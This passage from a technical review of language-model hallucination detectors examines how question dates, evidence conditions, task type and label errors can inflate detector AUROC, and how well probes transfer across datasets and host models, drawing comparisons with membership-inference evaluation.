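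Results from Tong and colleagues show how much mixing conditions can raise a detector's AUROC. They tested HaluNet on SQuAD questions, with Llama-3-8B as the host, and reported results separately for answers generated with and without a passage. The hallucination rate was 82.4% without a passage, where HaluNet's AUROC was 0.810, and 17.1% with one, where its AUROC was 0.839. If equal numbers of both kinds of answer were combined, and the detector rated every answer without a passage as more likely to be hallucinated than every answer with one, the combined AUROC would be about 0.92, although the detector would be no better at finding errors within either group.

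Reporting InnerExpert's 2026 scores separately for answers with and without evidence would show how much of its performance comes from this shortcut. This would need no new experiments, since the answers, labels and scores already exist.

### How reliable are the labels?

To check the judge, one person labelled 200 of the training answers without seeing its verdicts. The person and the judge agreed on 173 answers, or 86.5% (95% confidence interval about 82% to 91%).

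| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human: hallucinated | 80 | 7 |
| Human: correct | 20 | 93 |

In most of the disagreements, the judge had marked as hallucinated an answer that the person accepted. This is the same kind of error as marking "Greta Gerwig" as hallucinated because her name was not in the passage.

Fonseca and colleagues chose the 200 answers by comparing the judge's labels with those from a cruder method based on word overlap and similarity of meaning, taking equal numbers of agreements and disagreements. Disagreements are probably harder to label, so the judge may be more accurate on the full dataset than on this sample. On OLMoE, however, 83% of the answers are labelled "hallucinated", which was the less reliable of the two labels in the sample. The sample also came entirely from 2024 and 2025, so no human has checked the 2026 labels.

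Random mistakes in the training labels may not harm a detector much. Tong and colleagues flipped 20% of HaluNet's training labels at random, and its AUROC fell by only 0.008. Flipping 30% lowered it by 0.036. But a judge that regularly rejects true answers that go beyond the passage makes systematic mistakes, which a detector can learn to reproduce.

The human labels are weak evidence that part of a detector's AUROC of 0.938 comes from predicting the judge's habits rather than detecting falsehoods. Using the annotator's verdicts as scores to predict the judge's labels on the 200 answers would give an AUROC of (1 + 0.80 − 0.07) / 2 = 0.865. InnerExpert and HaluNet both had higher AUROCs against the judge's labels on the 2026 questions. The comparison is rough because the sample contains more difficult cases and the detectors give finer scores than a yes or no.

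Chance also affects the scores. If the 730 answers were independent, a common approximation would put the standard error of InnerExpert's AUROC at about 0.009 on Gemma and 0.010 on OLMoE, giving 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.92 to 0.96 and 0.91 to 0.95. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because each question has two answers, which may not be independent.

The 0.001 difference between XGBoost and HaluNet on Gemma is therefore negligible. HaluNet's 0.025 lead on OLMoE may be real, since it is about twice its standard error, assuming the two scores are independent.

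### Other datasets and the choice of threshold

Fonseca and colleagues also tested the detectors on 200 questions each from SQuAD, NQ-Open, a November 2025 version of FreshQA, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The table gives answer-level AUROC for InnerExpert with XGBoost and for HaluNet. The last column gives XGBoost's token-level F1, using the threshold from 2024 and 2025.

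| Dataset | Gemma, XGBoost | Gemma, HaluNet | OLMoE, XGBoost | OLMoE, HaluNet | Gemma, XGBoost, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, 2026 | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.953 | 0.782 |
| SQuAD | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.786 | 0.881 | 0.139 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.974 | 0.952 | 0.825 | 0.778 | 0.168 |
| NQ-Open | 0.865 | 0.835 | 0.926 | 0.842 | 0.116 |
| FreshQA | 0.843 | 0.836 | 0.943 | 0.804 | 0.175 |
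| Average | 0.912 | 0.901 | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.276 |

The claim that InnerExpert outperforms HaluNet is based on InnerExpert's higher average on both hosts. InnerExpert's lead comes from the other datasets, since HaluNet does about as well or better on the 2026 news. Three of OLMoE's scores are also imprecise, because the judge marked only 19 of its 400 answers as correct on TruthfulQA, 19 on NQ-Open and 22 on FreshQA.

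The paper is unclear about how the hosts answered the questions in those three datasets. The main text says that the datasets have no passages, so each host answered the questions only once, without evidence. But the paper's statistics list about 200 answers without evidence and 200 with it for each dataset. The appendix says that the "provided answer" served as evidence for TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, which could mean that the hosts saw the correct answer in the prompt, or that only the judge did.

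The OLMoE figures do not fit the first reading very well. OLMoE gave only 19 correct answers on NQ-Open, so it would have got at least 181 of 200 questions wrong with the correct answer in the prompt. Gemma's hallucination rate on these datasets is much lower, between 48.6% and 58.2%, as expected if half of the prompts included the answer. If they did, the evidence condition could also have raised the scores on the other datasets. On TruthfulQA, 194 of Gemma's 399 answers were hallucinated and 199 were written without evidence. If all the hallucinated answers were among those 199, the evidence rule alone would have an AUROC of 0.99.

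On Gemma, XGBoost's token F1 is 0.782 on the 2026 news but below 0.2 on every other dataset, even though its token-level AUROC on those datasets is between 0.678 and 0.802.

This may be because Fonseca and colleagues set the threshold using the same answers they had fitted the classifier to. XGBoost on Gemma used 1,000 decision trees of up to ten levels, the largest settings they tried. A classifier that large can fit its training data almost perfectly and give hallucinated tokens in that data scores close to 1. On unfamiliar questions, hallucinated tokens may score lower, so most could fall below the threshold. Logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, had token F1 scores between 0.629 and 0.751 on all five datasets.

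For XGBoost on Gemma, the threshold therefore transferred far better from 2025 news to 2026 news than to questions from another source. On FreshQA, the token F1 is only 0.175, even though the questions date from within the detector's training period.

Even on the 2026 news, a threshold from earlier data did not always work well. Flagging every answer as false would give an answer-level F1 of 0.705 on Gemma and 0.930 on OLMoE. The XGBoost version of the detector scored higher than that on Gemma (0.804) but lower on OLMoE (0.877). The MLP version scored higher on both Gemma (0.876) and OLMoE (0.950).

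## Detectors that read the date instead of the error

A classifier can appear to detect errors when it only detects whether a question is about something before or after the host model's training cutoff. If the host gets most earlier questions right and most later ones wrong, the classifier can use the year in the question as a shortcut. The presence of a passage could be a similar shortcut for InnerExpert.

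This can work well on real data. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, 197 history questions. The table counts refusals as incorrect.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 54 | 16 |
| After the cutoff | 13 | 114 |

A rule that predicts "correct" for every question from before the cutoff and "incorrect" for every later one classifies 54 + 114 = 168 of the 197 answers correctly, or 85%. Later questions account for 88% of the incorrect answers and 19% of the correct ones, so the rule's AUROC is (1 + 0.88 − 0.19) / 2, or about 0.84.

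But the rule can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers within either period, so its AUROC is 0.5 in both. It misses all 16 errors on the earlier questions. On the later questions it flags every answer, and because 90% of them are incorrect, its F1 is 0.95. Testing a detector only on later questions therefore stops this shortcut from raising its AUROC but not its F1.

A detector can learn the rule if its training questions cover dates before and after the host model's cutoff, as they do for Gemma 4 in Fonseca and colleagues' experiment. The wording of a question often indicates its period, so the detector doesn't need to be given an explicit date. Nearly all of Kazei's later questions mention a year. Simple features of the text distinguished earlier from later questions about 95% of the time, and a probe on Qwen's hidden states did so 98% of the time.

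The shortcut can also fail. On Kazei's science questions, Qwen was right 28.7% of the time before the cutoff and 42.0% after it. The same rule would be right on only 46% of those questions, with an AUROC of 0.43. Kazei thinks Qwen learned about some events after the cutoff, at companies such as OpenAI and SpaceX, in a later stage of training. Some questions may also have the wrong dates.

### Errors about things the model could have learned

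Kazei's dataset, ConfabQA, contains 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. They include questions about well-known facts, events after the cutoff, and obscure facts from before it. The obscure facts were probably in Qwen's training data, but Kazei expected such a small model to get them wrong. One of these questions is who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen confidently named someone else.

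| Questions | Number | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 | 62.2% |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 | 33.3% |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 | 19.5% |

Accuracy was 47.3% on all the questions from before the cutoff and 19.5% on those from after it. The obscure questions make the date less useful for predicting errors. Without them, the date rule would be right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for calling every answer incorrect. With them, it is right 68% of the time, slightly worse than the 70% for calling every answer incorrect.

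They also provide more errors from the earlier period, where Qwen gave 140 correct answers and 156 wrong ones. A probe that separates the correct answers from the wrong ones within that period can't be relying on which side of the cutoff a question falls on.

The line between well-known and obscure is subjective. For example, the obscure group includes a question about who the 27th president of the United States was. Qwen answered "Theodore Roosevelt" instead of William Howard Taft.

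### What the question alone gives away

Kazei's probes read Qwen's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before Qwen starts its answer. For each layer, a program reduces the 2,048 numbers in that state to 16 and fits a logistic classifier to them. It trains the classifier on four fifths of the questions and tests it on the rest, rotating the groups until it has tested every question. The results below are for the best layer.

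Kazei compared the probes with four classifiers that have no access to the hidden state:

- one that uses the words and word pairs in the question
- one that uses simple measurements, such as the question's length, the number of capitalised words and any year it mentions
- one that uses those measurements and the subject area
- one that also uses the category (well-known, obscure or post-cutoff)

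The last one uses a category that includes a person's judgement of how hard the question is, so it is not strictly a question-only baseline and is harder for the probe to beat.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "commonest label" column shows the result of always guessing the more frequent of the two outcomes.

| What the classifier predicts | Commonest label | Best baseline | Probe | Probe's lead (points) |
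|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, all questions | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

On questions from before the cutoff, the probe beats the most common label by 32 points. A classifier that doesn't use Qwen's hidden states comes within three points of the probe, and that gap is smaller than the probe's typical variation between test groups. On the obscure questions alone, the classifier does better than the probe. The 32-point gain is therefore not strong evidence that the hidden states indicate whether Qwen knows the answer.

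Other features of a question also predict whether the answer will be right, so removing the effect of the cutoff is not enough. Before the cutoff, Qwen answered 77% of the history questions correctly but only 27% of the cinema ones, so a detector can predict errors partly by recognising that a question is about a film.

The way ConfabQA was built may make its questions unusually predictable. Many come from templates, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in a given year, and near-copies can appear in both the training and test groups. This helps the probes as well as the baselines.

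The labels also affect the comparison. Qwen judged its own answers, and Google's Gemini, with web search, gave the same label to 87% of them. With Gemini's labels, the probe's lead over the word-based baseline rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correctness but fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals. The finding that Qwen's hidden states reveal much more about refusals than about correctness may depend partly on which model labels the answers. This check did not include the other baselines, and one of them might compare better with the probe under Gemini's labels.

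### What a refusal probe detects

All 147 of Qwen's refusals were to questions from after the cutoff. It refused none of the 153 obscure questions, though it got 102 of them wrong. Its refusals therefore seem to depend more on signs of a recent date than on whether it can answer correctly. By contrast, some models tested by Kini and colleagues refused RealtimeQA questions from 2023 and 2025 about equally often. Qwen's pattern is partly a result of how the dataset was made, since 330 of the post-cutoff questions came from files written to elicit refusals.

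The date alone can't explain how the probe separates refusals from wrong answers, because the probe's lead was larger when Kazei used only later questions. But the probe may be detecting little more than the answer's first word. Nearly all the refusals begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When Kazei converted the probe's weights into scores for possible next words, the ten highest-scoring words were all versions of "as".

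Kazei also tested shifting the hidden state in the direction the probe associates with refusal. All 30 answers tested were wrong before the shift. A strong shift made 97% of them open like refusals, but only 30% became actual refusals. One answer began with "As of 2024" and then named the wrong director of the film *Emilia Pérez*. Forcing the first word to be "As", without shifting the hidden state, produced refusals 37% of the time.

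Some of the refusals contain false claims. Asked who became US attorney general in February 2025, Qwen replied that there was no attorney general at that time. The Qwen judge counted this reply as a refusal. Gemini marked 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers.

### A stronger signal in Llama

Kazei ran the same tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The probe that separates refusals from wrong answers beat the best baseline by 16.3 points on Gemma but by only 2.2 points on Llama, a margin within the variation between test groups.

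Llama failed on 487 of the 488 later questions and refused to answer 475 of those. Its overall accuracy was still about the same as Qwen's, so it must have answered most of the earlier questions correctly. The date rule would therefore be right more than 90% of the time about whether Llama answered correctly. A correctness probe for Llama could score very well on the full dataset by detecting only the date.

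PopQA and TriviaQA offer a better test. Other researchers released both general-knowledge datasets before Llama's training ended, so neither divides questions by Llama's cutoff. Kazei drew 30 random samples from each, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and compared the probe with the best question-only baseline. The table shows the probe's average lead over that baseline in percentage points.

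| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, without refusals | 20.8 | 17.7 |

Llama refused to answer 62.9% of the PopQA questions, and the probe's labels count refusals as incorrect. Removing the refusals lowered Llama's lead only modestly, so most of the signal comes from differences between correct and wrong answers. Model size does not explain Llama's larger lead over Qwen either, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama but has a much smaller lead.

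In Llama, the signal also transfers between datasets. Kazei trained probes on ConfabQA, PopQA or TriviaQA and tested each on the other two. The Llama probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the most common label, which fell from an average of 18.9 points within a dataset to 15.2 across datasets. After transfer, the Qwen probes did slightly worse on average than that guess, and the Gemma probes did much worse, with two sharp drops when tested on PopQA. These figures don't compare the probes with question-only baselines, and they include refusals, which may account for part of Llama's success.

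Kazei suggests that the difference comes from Llama's training. In one stage, its developer, Meta, generated refusals for questions that the model confidently got wrong. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma do not describe a similar stage. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in many other ways.

The results come from a single author and from models with at most about four billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. No one systematically checked the reference answers before the experiments, and the answers to 400 of the later questions remain unverified. An automated check of these 400, itself unverified, flagged 22 as having wrong answers or false premises and 43 as ambiguous. Of the 488 later questions, 107 have recorded event dates before the dataset's stated cutoff of September 2024, including one about which album Taylor Swift released in April 2024.

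### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference, the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data, has the same problem. Researchers use it, for example, to look for copyrighted material or leaked test questions. A typical method, called an attack, scores a text by how well the model predicts it, since models tend to be better at predicting text they were trained on.

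To test an attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Companies often keep their training data secret, so it is convenient to choose members from well before the cutoff and non-members from after it. But an attack can then succeed by distinguishing old texts from new ones.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested this with blind baselines, which predict membership from the text without querying the model. One dataset was WikiMIA, whose members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and whose non-members are pages about events from 2023 or later. The simplest baseline predicts "member" if the latest date in the text is before 2023. It identified 52.3% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The best published attack identified 43.2%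 at the same false-alarm rate. A classifier based on the words in the text identified 94.7%.

Blind baselines matched or beat the best published attacks on all eight datasets tested. Some results are AUROC scores, and others are the share of members found at a fixed false-alarm rate.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members found, 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
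| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | members found, 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | members found, 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | members found, 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | members found, 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

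The first six datasets divide texts by date. For the last two, researchers collected members and non-members in slightly different ways, which left clues other than the date.

Even texts from one month apart can contain words that reveal their dates. Papers posted on arXiv in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used for drafts submitted to a particular conference. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and the conference's deadline was in the same month.

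Some of the blind baselines' leads over published attacks are too small to mean much, and the lead on BookMIA depends partly on recognising authors. When Das and colleagues split the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets, the blind AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below the published attack's 0.880. But a blind baseline should score about 0.5 on a fair test, so even 0.803 indicates a serious problem.

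The attacks might detect some memorisation as well as dates, but their scores on such datasets cannot show how much. Similarly, when a hallucination detector is tested on a mixture of questions from before and after the cutoff, its score cannot show how much it detects errors rather than dates.

### Matching members and non-members

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set out to remove these clues. They used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, and took non-members from the same kinds of source as the training data, such as academic papers, computer code and mathematics problems. They then searched the training data for members that resembled the non-members in their mix of words, in quality where the developers had applied a quality threshold, and in date where dates were available. In one collection of academic papers, the average dates of members and non-members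 are one day apart.

They also checked that the non-members were absent from the training data. They rejected any candidate text if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared anywhere in that data. The average overlap in the final dataset was 5.31%.

To test the matching, they trained a blind word-based classifier on each of the nine kinds of text. Its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.52 and averaged 0.50, which is good evidence that the overall mix of words no longer reveals membership. A few unusual texts could still be easy to identify, as Das and colleagues found in LAION-MI, whose creators had also tried to match members and non-members.

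On the matched texts, the two best of the 18 attacks each reached an average AUROC of only 0.68. One of them, Zlib, is among the simplest. It compares how well the model predicts a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it. The 15 attacks that do not train on labelled examples averaged 0.58.

Performance also varied greatly with the type of text. The more effective attacks averaged an AUROC of 0.86 on sets of purpose-built mathematics problems but 0.59 on everything else. Membership inference can still work without the date shortcut, but a high score on one kind of text is weak evidence that an attack will work on others.

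Shi and colleagues then made a second version for seven of the nine kinds of text, choosing members at random without the matching. This changed the attacks' AUROCs by up to 0.42, raising some and lowering others. On mathematical web pages, for example, the AUROC of an attack based on perplexity rose by 0.29, while Zlib's fell by 0.31. A mismatch between members and non-members can therefore make an attack look worse as well as better, so subtracting a fixed amount from scores on older datasets would not correct them.

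### When the question is enough

Predicting from the question alone is useful for some purposes. A system that can distinguish questions whose answers may change, such as which country has the largest economy in Africa, from those whose answers don't, such as the freezing point of water, can search for current information before it answers. It can do this without any information about what its language model has learned.

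Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, made the EverGreenQA dataset for this task. It has 4,757 questions in each of seven languages. Trained linguists labelled each question as evergreen if its answer stays the same or mutable if its answer can change. A classifier trained on these questions achieved an average F1 of 0.906, using a version of F1 that averages over both labels. GPT-4.1 scored 0.807 and random guessing scored 0.637.

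Such a classifier can help maintain question sets. Pletenev and colleagues used theirs to find questions in six popular datasets whose reference answers might be out of date. It marked 18% of the questions in Natural Questions, one of the six, as mutable. One of these asks where the next Winter Olympics will take place. The reference answer is "Beijing", but by 2025 the correct answer was Milan.

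The evergreen label also predicted when GPT-4o would search the web. Across 400 questions, labels assigned by people had a correlation of 0.77 with GPT-4o's decisions, and labels from the classifier had a correlation of 0.66. The correlation for measures of uncertainty was at most 0.36, but these measures came from other models, so GPT-4o's own uncertainty might have predicted its searches better.

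They also tested whether the classifier's score predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly. On its own, the score had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 on the six datasets, no better than chance. They still call it a powerful indicator of reliable knowledge, because it did well on four of the datasets by a different measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. Adding it to existing uncertainty scores helped in some cases and hurt in others.

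The low AUROC is unsurprising given the mix of questions. On Natural Questions, Llama correctly answered 39.9% of the evergreen questions and 34.4% of the mutable ones. With 18% of the questions mutable, a rule that predicts an error for every mutable question would have an AUROC of about 0.52. A rule based on the date reached 0.84 on Kazei's history questions because nearly all the later answers were incorrect. Both rules use only the question, so the difference between their scores reflects the choice of questions and how accurately the host answered them.

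A question-only score is also the same for every host, so it can't distinguish a model that has read about an event from one that hasn't. It is therefore not evidence that a model knows the limits of its own knowledge. It can still be useful in a detector if a company always uses the same host, because the question alone may predict many of that host's errors with little computation.

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, combined the two kinds of information. Their system predicts how long a fact is likely to stay true and lowers the host's confidence accordingly:

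adjusted confidence = original confidence × probability that the answer has not changed since training

In one example, a model trained in 2018 is 80% confident about who sang the American anthem at the Super Bowl. When someone asks in 2021, the system estimates a 90% probability that the answer has changed, so it lowers the confidence to 0.80 × 0.10, or 8%. The model's confidence about the world's tallest building falls only from 90% to about 85%.

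Zhang and Choi tested this on questions about facts that can change, using two older question-answering systems. The adjustment reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy, by 50% to 60%.

Calibration can improve without better detection of individual errors. In a separate test, Zhang and Choi set the confidence to zero for every answer that had actually changed between 2018 and 2021. For one system, based on Google's T5 model, this reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.12, but the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75.

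## How detectors fare when the dataset, model or kind of falsehood changes

The RealtimeQA questions from 2026 are about different events than those from 2024 and 2025, but Fonseca and colleagues used the same two hosts, prompt and judge for both periods, and nearly all the questions are short quiz questions about the news. Moving a detector to another dataset usually changes the format, subject and labelling method at once. InnerExpert's results suggest that this is a much harder test, since the token F1 of its XGBoost version on Gemma was far lower on every other dataset than on the 2026 news.

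### A shortcut in RAGTruth

RAGTruth contains 17,790 responses that six language models wrote to 2,965 prompts. Human annotators marked the hallucinated parts. The models answered everyday questions, summarized news stories, or described businesses based on lists of attributes. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote that an Indian restaurant offers free WiFi, although the restaurant's list gave WiFi as "no".

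Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, noticed that business descriptions contain hallucinations far more often than the other responses do. Among Llama-2-7B-Chat's test responses, 82% of the descriptions contain one, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries. They therefore tried a rule that labels every description as hallucinated and everything else as correct. If the three tasks are equally common, descriptions make up 54% of the hallucinated responses and 12% of the correct ones, so the rule's AUROC is

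(1 + 0.54 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.71

This matches the figure Dubanowska and colleagues report. To control for the shortcut, they scored each task separately. The table compares the rule with three detectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses. ReDeEP combines measures of how much the model attends to the supplied text and how much its stored knowledge alters the output. SAPLMA and the logistic regression are classifiers trained on the model's hidden states.

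| Detector | Questions | Descriptions | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task rule | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

Every detector has a higher AUROC on the mixture than on any single task. A simple classifier on Llama's hidden states also identified the description prompts perfectly, because they contain data in JSON format. This shows that information about the format is available to the detectors, but doesn't prove that they use it. Mixing answers written with and without evidence can raise InnerExpert's AUROC in the same way.

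Pooling several host models has a similar but smaller effect. *Grounding Probes* reports that its AUROC on all six RAGTruth models together is 0.028 higher than the average of the six separate scores, because the models' hallucination rates range from 9.3% to 55.8%.

### From one dataset to another

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to SQuAD questions. The AUROC was 0.514 for logistic regression and 0.552 for SAPLMA, both close to chance. Logistic regression trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth scored 0.448. When trained and tested on SQuAD, it reached 0.686, so the hidden states contained a usable signal that the RAGTruth classifier had not learned.

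ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but a researcher has to choose its settings. Its AUROC on the Dolly dataset was 0.622 when the settings were chosen on Dolly and 0.501 when they were chosen on another dataset, RAGTruth.

These results probably overstate how badly detectors transfer in general. People labelled RAGTruth but a language model labelled the SQuAD answers, so the labelling method changed along with the dataset. The classifiers were also only slightly better than chance before the task changed. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained and tested logistic regression on a single RAGTruth task, its AUROC was 0.56 to 0.60, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 across tasks. They acknowledge that some detectors may do much better on particular pairs of datasets.

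*TriLens* (2026) reports one such detector, which computes a provisional next-token distribution at each layer of the host model and uses the entropy of these distributions. Its AUROC averaged 0.848 when it was trained on one of four benchmarks and tested on another, and 0.907 when it was trained and tested on the same benchmark. SAPLMA averaged 0.678 in the cross-benchmark tests, well above its score on SQuAD in the earlier experiment.

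How well a detector transfers between sets of medical questions depends on the particular datasets. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trained a separate detector for BioMistral-7B, a medical language model, on each of four datasets and tested each detector on all four. MedMCQA and MedQA contain exam questions, while the two PubMedQA sets contain questions about research papers. The table gives what the paper calls detection quality, where higher is better.

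| Trained on | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, artificial | PubMedQA, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| MedQA | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PubMedQA, artificial | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| PubMedQA, labelled | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The detector trained on the artificial PubMedQA questions keeps much of its performance on the other PubMedQA set but falls to about 0.5 or below on the exam questions. Moving between the PubMedQA sets is the change here most like moving from one year's news quizzes to the next, because the questions come from related sources. Good performance on the other PubMedQA set would not have predicted the failure on the exam questions.

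Some datasets are also easier than others. The detector trained on MedQA did better on the artificial PubMedQA questions than on MedQA itself. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found the same pattern with a probe on Gemma 3 4B. The probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.702 on that dataset but 0.809 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. A probe trained on BioASQ scored 0.969 on its own dataset but only 0.626 and 0.646 on the two others. A high score on a new dataset can therefore reflect easy questions as well as good transfer, and a very high score on the original dataset does not predict good transfer.

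### Probes for invented names and dates

The strongest evidence that probes can transfer comes from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They asked language models for long, detailed answers on subjects including biology, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates, citations and similar details, and used web search to label each one as supported or not.

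A trained linear probe scores each token from the host model's hidden state, and each name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens. A second version, the LoRA probe, also adds small trainable matrices to the host's layers, so training can change the hidden states. The training data for the two main hosts was about 25,000 answers from five models. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The baseline is the best of perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy.

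| Test set | What changes from the training data | Best baseline | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | new prompts of the same kind | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | medical prompts from a new source | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | new questions from a dataset used in training | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | mathematical solutions | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

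The TriviaQA score is high partly because the training data included other TriviaQA questions. HealthBench is a better test of transfer, although its answers are also long and full of checkable details.

Mathematics is the largest change, because the solutions contain no names or dates to check. As with InnerExpert, a solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, which tends to be higher for longer solutions. A model may write more when it struggles with a problem, so some of the AUROC could come from length. A baseline that uses only the solution's length would help show how much. The advantage over other methods also depends on the host model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored 0.845 on MATH, slightly below semantic entropy at 0.852.

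A probe's performance also depends on the length of the answers it was trained on. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of short-answer probes when tested on short answers. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 below long-answer probes when tested on long answers. InnerExpert's hosts wrote at most 65 tokens per answer, so its results on later news are weak evidence of how it would do on a long report about the same events.

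Several differences could explain why these probes transferred so much better than those trained on RAGTruth. Their training data covered more subjects, and they targeted false statements about the world, whereas the RAGTruth detectors targeted conflicts with a supplied text. Probably more important, a long answer often contains both real and invented names, and a probe cannot distinguish them by recognising the type of prompt because both come from the same prompt. The type of prompt could still help a little across the whole dataset if requests for citations lead to more inventions than questions about famous people do.

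The labels are imperfect too. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The probes are also too unreliable for many uses. In LongFact answers, the LoRA probe on Llama-3.3-70B finds 72% of the unsupported details at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

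### Changing the model that writes or reads the answer

When a detector uses a language model's internal signals, a change of model can mean that a different model writes the text while the same one supplies the signals, or that a new model supplies the signals.

Detectors still work fairly well when the only change is which model wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues tested each of their five models' probes on text from the other four, and AUROC was usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) also reports that probes generalise to text from other models when a smaller open model processes it. *Grounding Probes* left one of the six RAGTruth models out of training in three ways, two of which made no clear difference.

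The reading model's knowledge may still limit the detector. All of Obeso and colleagues' probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model cannot recognise some true statements that a larger one makes. Similarly, if a model from 2024 reads a newer model's correct answer about an event in 2026, the right name may be as unfamiliar to it as an invented one.

Detectors have much more trouble when the model that supplies their signals changes. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) trained a small neural network to detect hallucinated responses from the probabilities a model gives its 20 most likely candidates for each token. The network processes these probabilities in order. They trained one version on probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B and another on probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, then tested each version on the other model's probabilities. The scores below are macro-F1,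 the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct responses.

| Detector trained on | Tested with the same model | Tested with the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's probabilities | 0.670 | 0.540 |
| Qwen's probabilities | 0.627 | 0.51 |

Random guessing in proportion to the two labels would score 0.507. Both models read the same existing responses with the same labels, so the change in signals must have caused the fall. The threshold may explain part of the fall, because one model may be more confident than the other across all responses. AUROC would show whether the detector still ranked the responses correctly, but Shapiro and colleagues did not report it for the swap.

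*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did measure AUROC in a similar test. Classifiers trained on one model's hidden states scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on another's. AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, so a bad threshold cannot explain these scores. Each model learns its own internal representation, so the 700th number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 700th in another's. Features based on the distances between tokens' hidden states transferred better, at 0.62 to 0.67. But perplexity, which needs no training, scored about 0.63 in the same comparison, and semantic entropy scored about 0.75.

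The practical solution is to retrain the detector for each model. Shapiro and colleagues trained separate detectors for eight models, with overall scores between 0.59 and 0.67, and estimate that training each one takes minutes on a single graphics processor. Retrained detectors can still perform very differently from one model to another. After training on chat, summaries and other general tasks, the Llama version scored 0.768 on algorithmic problems, while the Qwen version scored 0.327.

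### When false tokens are ten times as common

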